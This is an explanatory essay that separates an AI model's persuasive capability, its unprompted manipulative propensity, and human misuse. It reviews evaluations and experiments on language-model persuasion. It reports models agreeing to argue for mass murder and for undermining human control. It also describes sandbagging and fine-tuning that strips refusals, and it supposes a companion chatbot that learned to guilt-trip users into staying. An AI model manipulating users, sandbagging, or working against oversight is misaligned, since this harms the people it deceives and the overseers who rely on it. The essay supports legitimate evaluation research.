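# Persuasion capability, manipulative propensity and human misuse: telling three AI risks apart

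## The three questions inside "persuasion risk"

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change what people believe and do. People who work on AI safety often call the dangers of this "persuasion risk", a label that covers three separate questions. The first concerns persuasive capability, which is how far a model can shift someone's beliefs or behaviour when a person directs it to and draws out its best performance. The second concerns manipulative propensity, which is how often a model manipulates in a specified kind of situation when nobody has told it to. The third concerns human misuse, in which people use a model to deceive or manipulate others for their own ends. The question here is how much more they achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have had, a difference known as the model's uplift.

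Suppose a chatbot uses guilt and invented deadlines to get a user to sign a petition against a new road. The same conversation, word for word, could involve any of three risks. In one case, a tester told the chatbot to use those tactics to find out whether it could get the signature, and the tester has learned something about capability. In a second case, the chatbot was helping the user book a hall for a residents' meeting. The council gives priority to groups with a petition on file, so the chatbot pressed her to sign one that night, though nobody had asked for a petition or for pressure. This is evidence of propensity. In a third case, a campaigner against the road deployed the chatbot under a false name to talk to every household in the district. This is misuse, and its seriousness depends on how many signatures volunteers with leaflets would have collected anyway.

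The remedies differ too. A developer can try to train a model not to pressure users unasked, but that does little to stop the campaigner, who told the model to persuade people. To counter him, the developer needs refusals, account monitoring and a way to detect influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to sway opinion or behaviour in a target population.

### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

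Google DeepMind later based its manipulation tests on distinctions drawn in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines persuasion as any influence, fair or unfair, that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and that the person could in theory resist. This excludes coercion (influence through, for example, an imminent threat to someone's body) and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). Some writers use the word more broadly, to include force and threats, and others more narrowly, for appeals to reason only.

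They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make the decision worse. For example, a speaker might create false urgency or stir up fear to stop someone thinking. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. A chatbot can also manipulate a user without saying anything untrue, for example by making her feel guilty about not signing a petition.

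El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a finer distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, between manipulation that bypasses reason by operating outside the person's awareness and manipulation that counters reason by triggering an emotion or desire that she notices but that conflicts with her judgement. Guilt over the petition would usually counter reason, since the user knows she feels guilty. Users cannot report manipulation they never noticed, so asking them about it afterwards will not detect the first kind.

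The philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues earlier defined manipulation as both intentional and covert. Neither requirement transfers easily to a chatbot, because people dispute whether a model intends anything, and the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples to the idea that manipulation must be covert. El-Sayed and colleagues require only that manipulative output be likely to convince people by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Under this definition, a judge (a person or another model) can read a transcript and count manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics such as an appeal to guilt. The count will be rough because real conversations mix fair and unfair means. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

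The philosopher Robert Noggle calls manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, which means that it always counts against an act, even one that ends well, though other considerations can outweigh it. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt his view that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator fails to respect a person's autonomy by not engaging her critical thinking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses Noggle's later phrase for what manipulation induces in its target, a "faulty mental state". Panic about a deadline that does not exist would be an example.

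Influence can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when influence bypasses or weakens someone's reasoning, and manipulation involves it by definition, whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off. Manipulation causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action goes against the person's interests.

Either harm can occur without the other. If the new road really would have ruined the user's street, an honest argument would also have persuaded her to sign, so the guilt harmed only her reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which someone is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

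Testers need different methods to measure process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is visible in a transcript. To measure outcome harm, researchers have to start with efficacy, the change in people's beliefs or behaviour after contact with a model, measured against a comparison group. Efficacy alone does not establish that the persuasion was unfair, since a user may have signed a petition because the arguments were good. It does not establish harm either. Researchers cannot ethically do real damage to participants, so studies such as that of Akbulut and colleagues use only low-stakes stand-ins, such as petitions.

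### Capability thresholds, and where "can it" and "would it" parted

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger. Developers usually act when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards or stops deployment. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes as exploratory and ties to abilities that people could misuse. Because this type of threshold depends on what a model can do, a moderately persuasive model could stay below it indefinitely even if it pressured its users every day without being asked to.

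*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the distinction between what a model can do and what it would do its familiar form. The paper's contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes. They defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a significant erosion of public discourse. They proposed dangerous capability evaluations to establish whether a model is able to cause such harm, and alignment evaluations to establish whether it has the propensity to.

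"Persuasion and manipulation" is one of nine entries in their list of dangerous capabilities, alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. It covers how effectively a model can shape people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and get them to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts. The entry does not distinguish between fair and unfair means. That is reasonable for a list of abilities, but it means a model can score highly without manipulating anyone.

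Shevlane and colleagues add a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This assumption is cautious. It is also practical, because a developer can act on a capability result without first working out who would misuse the model or whether the model would misbehave by itself. But for persuasion, assuming the worst about both users and the model means that the result can't distinguish the campaigner example from the hall booking example.

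The "would it" half had its own fault from the start because it combined two kinds of failure. Shevlane and colleagues listed five behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for. Several concern a model that acts on its own account, for instance by pursuing goals that neither developer nor user supplied, or by resisting shutdown. The last is whether the model resists malicious users who try to reach its dangerous capabilities. A model that gives way to such a user is doing what a person asked, which is a different failure from acting on its own account. It is better called compliance, meaning a model's willingness to manipulate when a user or operator requests it. Compliance bears on misuse because it determines how easily a propagandist gets the model to work for him, but it does not measure propensity.

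### Sorting a case or a test

We can sort an incident, a test result or an argument about persuasion by asking three questions: who set the aim, who chose the manipulative means, and what the result is being compared with. Here, a model "chose" a tactic if it produced the tactic without being instructed to, whether or not it has a mind.

If a person set the aim and ordered the manipulation, the result concerns capability when the researcher measured the effect on people, and compliance when the researcher counted how often the model obeyed. If the manipulative means came from the model, the result bears on propensity. Measuring uplift requires comparing what a person achieves with the model to what the same person, or a similar one, achieves with older software, hired writers or a telephone. An experiment in which a chatbot persuades people better than a leaflet shows some persuasive capability,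 but it does not show whether a campaign that already employs good canvassers would gain from the chatbot.

In a test, the aim and the means depend largely on what the model's instructions contain. Four conditions cover the range.

| What the instructions contain | Who set the aim | Who chose the manipulative means | What a tester can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to manipulate | A person | A person | Capability, from effects on people; compliance, from refusals |
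| A persuasive goal, with no order to manipulate | A person | The model | Propensity under a persuasive goal |
| An unrelated task | A person set the task; the model made persuasion a step towards it | The model | Propensity to manipulate as a means to other ends |
| Nothing beyond ordinary conversation | The model, or whatever its training rewarded | The model | Propensity in everyday use |

If a model manipulates poorly when told to, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, unless the tester worked hard at elicitation, which means using prompts, fine-tuning and tools to draw out the model's best performance. Telling a model to manipulate also resembles misuse, since a propagandist would give the same instruction. This test can provide one arm of an uplift study, but the study also needs a separate arm of people working without the model.

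A model given only a persuasive goal is like a sales assistant or a fundraiser, with someone to convince and a free choice of methods. Akbulut and colleagues call this non-explicit steering, though they also instructed the model not to deceive, which lowers the rate of manipulation. The rate measured in this setting applies to models with a persuasive goal and may not carry over to a model doing other work, such as drafting a spreadsheet.

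The hall booking is an example of an unrelated task. In such a test, manipulating someone should help the model finish its task, but honest ways to finish must also exist. Otherwise, the tester has effectively told the model to manipulate. Ordinary conversation offers no such incentive, so any manipulation there comes from habits the model learned in training. Even a low rate of guilt-tripping matters, because over millions of conversations it affects many people.

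None of the last three conditions gives an uplift figure, but they can still matter to a misuse case if a campaigner asks only for signatures and the model supplies pressure he had not thought of. The model chose the means, but the campaigner set the aim and benefits from the result. The case is therefore both propensity under a persuasive goal, which concerns the people testing the model, and misuse, which concerns the people investigating the campaign.

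### Agreeing to a harmful request

Researchers often use the word "propensity" for tests of whether models agree to harmful persuasion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) uses it for its Attempt to Persuade Eval. The test contains 600 claims, a hundred in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and acts described as "non-controversially harmful", such as mass murder and human trafficking. The model under test receives a claim and an order to persuade the user of it as though its life depended on success. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user, who starts at 20 or below on a belief scale from 0 to 100. A judge model then marks whether each reply attempts to persuade, and another model flags refusals. The reported experiments do not track whether the simulated user's belief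 changes, so they do not measure how effective the persuasion is.

Every model argued for the harmless claims. GPT-4o also attempted persuasion in 59 out of 100 cases on the clearly harmful ones, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30%, while o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that refused nearly everything. Kowal and colleagues then turned the same harmful topics into direct requests for help committing the act ("can you help me"). GPT-4o refused all of these requests, even though it had attempted persuasion on most of the same topics.

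The figure for GPT-4o is reasonably robust. When Kowal and colleagues swapped in other judges and another simulated user, the model's attempt rate on the harmful topics stayed between 56% and 74%. Human annotators agreed with the judge 84% of the time on a sample that excluded plain refusals.

This figure measures compliance, meaning how often the model agreed to persuade when told to. A person set the aim and ordered the persuasion in the prompt, and the judge did not assess whether the model persuaded fairly. Kowal and colleagues come close to saying this when they discuss the claims about human control over AI. They write that their direct prompting "evaluates compliance with an explicit instruction", and contrast it with a misaligned system that builds a user's trust over time to avoid detection and a decision assistant that uses persuasion to sabotage the outcome. A researcher would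 need the unrelated-task condition to test for either of those.

Readiness to obey a harmful order could also be classed as a propensity, as Shevlane and colleagues did, since it is a kind of disposition. Kowal and colleagues also suggest that willingness to undermine control on request may correlate with misalignment. But until someone shows this by testing the same models for both compliance and unprompted behavior, a compliance score is weak evidence about what a model does unasked.

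*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reuses the topics and the doubting simulated user from the Attempt to Persuade Eval but removes the instruction to persuade, which brings the set-up close to ordinary conversation. The model tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In its first replies, it argued for the claim in 91% of cases on harmless facts, 78% on controversial issues, 59% on harmless opinions, 25% on undermining human control and 23% on conspiracy theories. It made no attempts to persuade on the plainly harmful topics.

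Most of this unprompted persuasion is probably not manipulation. If a user doubts that the Earth orbits the Sun and the model explains why it does, the judge records an unprompted attempt to persuade, even though the user has received a fair argument. Chang and colleagues measured how often one model persuades without being asked. To measure manipulative propensity, they would also have had to count manipulative cues. Their score of zero can't be compared directly with the earlier compliance scores either, because the Qwen model Kowal and colleagues tested was different and larger.

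Compliance also changes quickly, as one would expect of something that developers train for. Kowal and colleagues reported their results to Google, and the June 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on physical violence and the sexual assault of minors about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. FAR.AI, the research organisation where several of the test's creators work, later reported results for newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost none of the plainly harmful persuasion. They also refused 15 to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, where refusals had been close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro did not keep the earlier gain and complied with almost every request, including those on mass murder.

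The summary of *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* aptly calls these rates "compliance". A developer can use them to judge its refusal training, and an extremist recruiter could use them to choose which model to try. They don't show that GPT-5.1 is less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to guilt-trip a user who never asked for persuasion, or that it is worse at persuading once someone gets around its refusals.

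### When the model picks from a list of tactics

PersuSafety is harder to classify because it combines a compliance test with something closer to a propensity test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, 2025) wrote 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as selling a dubious financial plan by overstating its returns, and 100 ethically neutral ones. One model plays the persuader and another the target, for up to 15 turns. Human annotators check whether the persuader refused. If it went ahead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores the conversation for 15 unethical tactics, from guilt-tripping and false scarcity to social isolation, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Human checkers put the accuracy of those scores at 92.6%.

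Across eight models, how often a model refused unethical tasks did not predict how much it used unethical tactics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more unethical tasks than any other model, yet it used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a gap in safety training, which teaches models to refuse unethical tasks but not to behave ethically in the tasks they accept. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because each model's tactic score covers only the tasks it accepted. A model that refuses most tasks is therefore scored on a smaller and possibly unusual set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded its own conversations.

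The neutral tasks seem to test propensity, since a person set a harmless goal and any guilt-tripping would apparently come from the model. Even on these tasks, scores for manipulative tactics rose when the persuader had information about the target's weak points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals went from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. With GPT-4o as persuader, situational pressure such as time limits or penalties for failure raised the average score across all tactics from 0.24 to 0.29.

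The neutral tasks do not test propensity, because the persuader's prompt lists persuasion strategies with definitions and tells the model to select among them according to the target's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities". A model that then plays on an anxious person's anxiety is following instructions. The model does choose the tactic, but from a list that a person wrote and with advice on how to choose, so the neutral tasks fall between ordering it to manipulate and giving it only a persuasive goal. The increases do show that models can fit their tactics to a target's weak points when the prompt encourages it, which is evidence of ability and compliance. To test propensity, a researcher would have to rerun the tasks without the list and the advice.

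PersuSafety's refusal rates measure compliance, as does the Attempt to Persuade Eval. Neither test measures efficacy on real people, and neither gives an uplift figure, because there is no comparison with a person working without the model. In PersuSafety, Liu and colleagues also score how persuasive each model was, but both the target and the judge are models.

### The companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Suppose an operator wants users to keep coming back, so it trains its model on a reward that rises with time spent in the app. Nobody tells the model to use guilt, but during training, replies that make people feel bad about leaving keep them in the app longer. The finished model then answers "goodnight" by saying how lonely it will be.

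A human set the aim and the model found the means, so this is propensity under a persuasive goal. In the tests described so far, that goal was in the instructions, where a tester could read it and remove it. Here it comes from training, so a tester who inspects the app's instructions may find only a request to be warm and wrongly conclude that the model has no persuasive goal. The tester could still detect the behaviour in the ordinary-conversation condition by saying goodnight to the app a few hundred times and counting the cues.

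Chang and colleagues provide some evidence that training can leave such habits behind. They fine-tuned their small model on truthful arguments about harmless topics, then repeated the test without any instruction to persuade. Attempts to persuade rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from none to 4% on plainly harmful topics. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and a single model judged the results with no human check. The judge counted all attempts to persuade, whether fair or unfair. The experiment shows that a habit of persuading can spread beyond the topics in the training data, but not that a retention reward produces guilt-tripping.

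The classification can change while the app is running. Suppose the operator reads the transcripts, sees that the lonely goodnights keep people online, and leaves them in. A person has now adopted the manipulative means as well as the aim, so the app becomes a case of misuse by the operator. The relevant comparison changes too. Comparing the app with the same app trained without the reward shows what the reward did to the model. To measure what the operator gains, one would instead compare the app with whatever else the operator could have used, such as push notifications written by a marketing department.

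The law need not draw the same distinctions. Chang and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits both systems whose objective is manipulation and systems that merely have that effect. Akbulut and colleagues note that the prohibition applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could therefore act against the app without establishing whether the guilt tactic came from a designer or from the model's training. The operator's engineers do need to know, because they can delete the lonely goodnight message if a designer wrote it into the instructions, but have to change the reward and train again if the model learned it that way.

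## Measuring what a model can do when directed

To measure persuasive capability, a researcher directs a model to change what people believe or do, then compares them with people it did not try to persuade. She first chooses which behaviour to target and in whom. She picks a version of the model that will not refuse, and looks for the prompts and training that make it most persuasive. Then she randomly assigns participants to the two groups, records what they believe and preferably something they do that requires them to give something up, and asks them again weeks or months later.

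Much of the evidence comes from three sets of experiments that Kobi Hackenburg led or co-led at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

Because participants are randomly assigned to talk to the model or not, the researcher can attribute a later difference between the groups to the conversation. Most studies report that difference in percentage points. Suppose 20% of the comparison group sign the petition against the road, and 33% of the people who talked to the chatbot do. The effect is 13 percentage points. A press release could call the same result a 65% increase, which sounds larger.

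Studies of yes-or-no outcomes often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of signing are the number of people who sign divided by the number who don't. In the invented comparison group, 20 people sign for every 80 who don't, so the odds are 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 means the chatbot doubles the odds to 0.5, or one signer for every two people who don't sign, so about 33% sign. Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio of 2 for twice as many signatures, which would be 40%.

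How much the two readings differ depends on the share of the comparison group that signs. If 1% sign, an odds ratio of 2 almost doubles the number of signatures, which is only about one more per hundred people. If 80% sign, the same odds ratio raises the rate to 89%. Readers therefore learn little from an odds ratio without the comparison group's rate.

Researchers also use percentage points to measure different things. In many political experiments, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and a ten-point effect is a change in the average rating. Everyone may have moved by ten points, or a fifth of the group by fifty. Other researchers measure the share of people who support the policy, so a ten-point effect in their studies can't be compared with a ten-point change in average rating.

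### The behaviour, the people and the model

How persuasive a model appears can depend on the combination of what a tester measures and whom they recruit. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked UK adults what they thought of a real petition and whether they would sign it. Conversations with AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and produced signatures mainly among people who did. A tester who recruits only sceptics could conclude that a model changes minds but can't get anyone to act, and one who recruits only sympathisers could conclude the opposite.

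Results also depend on the version of the model, because safeguards can make a model refuse the task. Refusals hardly matter on ordinary politics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, checked thousands of conversations about the minimum wage and immigration and found only one in which a model declined to argue its assigned side. But many models refuse to attempt persuasion for fraud or extremist recruitment. If a tester records these refusals as low capability, she has measured the developer's safeguards, and the model may still be persuasive for anyone who gets around them.

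A developer can test a version of the model without refusal training, but outsiders have to remove the refusals themselves, usually by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Kowal and colleagues point out that this can damage the model's writing, so that it will argue for any position but unpersuasively. They developed a variant of the method that, by their account, removes most refusals while keeping the model about as persuasive as before. A tester could check this by comparing the original and modified models on a harmless topic, where both will argue, before trusting the modified model's results on a harmful one.

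### What each kind of elicitation adds

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says testers should aim for the score a model could reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use. This standard gives no clear stopping point, because there is always some further improvement to find. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) raises a separate problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. The framework calls for testers to draw out the model's abilities in a way that overcomes sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

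The most detailed evidence on eliciting persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers then used AI tools, validated against professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 claims the models had made.

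| What changed | Gain in persuasion, in points | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Rose with size among models tuned in the same way |
| A newer release of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
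| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, too small to tell from zero | Rose by 4.9 points |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% accurate, against 78% with other prompts |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | No separate figure |

Larger models were more persuasive on average, but size made no reliable difference among the models that companies had tuned by their own undisclosed methods. The newer GPT-4o, for example, persuaded people better than GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger. Personalisation, which many people feared most, never added as much as one point, even when the model was given a participant's politics, age, education and reasons for holding a view.

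For the method in the third row, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points to the companies' finished models. A tester who examines only the largest commercial models could therefore miss much of what a group with modest resources can build.

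When the researchers selected the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.5 points. With these combinations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, four times the average, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

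### Facts, falsehoods and manipulation

The number of checkable claims a model makes seems to explain much of its persuasiveness. Prompts that led a model to make more of these claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. Prompts built on other theories did worse. Two of them, which had the model appeal to the user's moral values or draw out the user's views before arguing, did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

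If the facts are accurate and relevant, this is rational persuasion, however large the shift. But many of the claims were false, and misrepresenting information can be manipulation. The 15.9 points include both, and we can't tell from the figure alone how much of each.

Inaccurate claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, a little less persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts starts to run out of true ones. That is still a danger, but a different one from a model that persuades better by lying.

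### Capability belongs to the model as prompted and tuned

The most useful independent check comes from Chen, Kalla and Le at Yale, who tested the same facts-and-evidence prompt, word for word, on seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the prompt was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Claude and Grok models somewhat more persuasive and OpenAI's much less so. In one experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20.4 points with the plain prompt, more than any of the three rival models, but by only 11.0 points with the facts prompt, less than any of them.

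Those estimates have standard errors of two to five points, so their exact ranking deserves little weight. But the drop itself looks real. GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 in the earlier and larger of the two experiments.

Chen and colleagues suggest that whether the prompt works depends on the model, which fits their data but does not explain why it stopped working. They also had a model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger shifts in opinion, but urging the user to take some action was. The causation in this second finding may run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the user already agrees. Their study covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the earlier study, and Hackenburg's group has since found the link between information and attitudes again in new experiments. The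 link probably holds on average, but a tester can't assume that the prompt that worked best on last year's model will work on this year's.

A persuasion score therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, tuning and test format. In these data, GPT-5 is more persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the plain prompt but not with the other prompt. The score can also change when a company updates a model under the same name, as happened between the two releases of GPT-4o. To claim that a model falls below some level of capability, a developer needs to try several prompts and at least one kind of persuasion training, and to test again after substantial changes.

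OpenAI's early tests, from 2024 and early 2025, predate most of this evidence. In one, the company compared models' arguments with replies that people had written on a Reddit debate forum. In others, one model tried to persuade another to do something, such as hand over money. Ratings of an argument don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and success in persuading a model is weak evidence about persuading people. Test results may also not hold after a model is updated. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* says the company ran its two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final version and judged that the results still applied to the released version, which had had a little more training. That judgment may well have been right, but a persuasion test on the released version would have shown whether it was.

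### What to compare the model with

A researcher first has to choose between testing static text and testing conversation. Static text is cheap to test, every participant reads the same words, and it matches the posts and leaflets that campaigns already use. But people use chatbots through conversation, which is also more persuasive, so a test that uses only static text will understate what a chatbot can do. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote, and GPT-4.5 was 52% (3.6 points) more persuasive.

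The comparison group raises a similar choice:

- With no contact at all, the researcher gets the total effect of the encounter, including any effect of simply chatting with a machine for ten minutes.
- A chat about a neutral subject removes that part, and has become the usual choice in Hackenburg's work.
- Information cards give people the relevant facts without a conversation. They show what the model adds beyond the facts, which is useful for someone looking for manipulation. They suit a capability test less well if finding and arranging facts is most of what makes the model persuasive.
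- A human persuader shows whether the model does better than people, but the answer depends on which people, how well they prepared and what the rules allowed them to do.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted under a minute, though, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across seven turns. The result can help a campaign choose between the two formats, but it doesn't show that the model argues better than the advocate would have in a conversation of the same length.

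Until recently, models and people were about equally persuasive in direct comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied considerably between studies. The models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in four of the seven studies the model wrote a single message and never replied to participants.

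### Debate champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policies.

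The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points on the 100-point scale. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people by 5.6 points, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9. They beat the strongest human group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000.

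Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the model would have written in their place. Coaching cut the model's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points. These figures differ from 4.6 because they compare each group with the models in its own experiment. The debaters themselves improved by one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

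When held to roughly human speed and length, a model did lose its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Without the restriction, the models produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction also cut the model's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This fits the idea that the models win by volume of information, but length, delay and the number of claims all changed at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

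The contest rules also somewhat favoured the AI. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Campaign staff who can paste in prepared answers might do better than the debaters did. However, every model in the policy experiments, including GPT-5.4, had the facts-and-evidence prompt. If that prompt makes OpenAI's newer models less persuasive, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest it may, the experiments understate what those models can do.

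### From opinions to signatures and money

Moving a slider to report agreement takes almost no effort, and some people will do it to please the researcher. A careful test therefore also measures whether participants will give up time, money or privacy. In the petition experiments, participants who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. Conversations with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in an experiment with 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in a second with 9,950.

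Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing in either experiment. The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that brought in the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies reached 23.7 points.

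The two experiments could have missed a modest correlation, because one compared only 15 conditions and the other only eight strategies, which differed little in how many signatures they produced. Even so, a developer that tunes and tests a model only on how well it changes opinions has no good reason to assume that it has found the model's best performance at getting people to act.

The fourth of the 2026 experiments measured charitable giving. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with a model about a neutral subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

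Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence either way. It was measured in typed conversations between strangers over a pound the participant had just received. The canvassers might do better in person, and nobody has tested whether the lead holds for large or monthly gifts.

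### Measuring again later

A rating taken right after a conversation may reflect a real change of mind or only a passing mood. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which describes an experiment where people talked to an AI chatbot about politics, acknowledges that it can't fully separate the two because of this timing. Researchers can address this by asking the same people again later.

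In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The debaters and canvassers study had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from its policy experiments rated the same issues again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

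How much the fading matters depends on the behaviour the tester chose at the start. A petitioner needs only one signature from each person, and a fraudster only one payment, so an effect that lasts an hour is enough. An election campaign needs the effect to last until polling day, or else has to keep talking to people. No one yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

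Even a lasting effect would have been measured on people whom researchers paid to take part, for a median of 14 minutes in the policy experiments. The capability test therefore doesn't measure how many people would talk to a chatbot without being paid. Suppose the test finds that a chatbot wins ten extra signatures per hundred conversations, and the campaigner against the road sends it to 100,000 households. He gains 10,000 signatures if every household talks to it, but only 100 if one household in a hundred does.

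## Measuring whether a model manipulates unasked

Researchers measure manipulative propensity by giving a model opportunities to manipulate without telling it to, then calculating the share of those opportunities in which it does. The same model can have very different rates in different situations, so each rate describes only the situation in which it was measured.

Suppose the hall-booking chatbot pressures users in 20% of bookings where a petition would move them up the queue, and in 0.1% of bookings where a petition makes no difference. A tester who uses equal numbers of both kinds will report a rate of about 10%, while a tester who makes only one booking in ten depend on a petition will report about 2%. Both have counted correctly, but a council can't use either rate to predict how the chatbot will treat its residents unless it knows how often a petition matters there.

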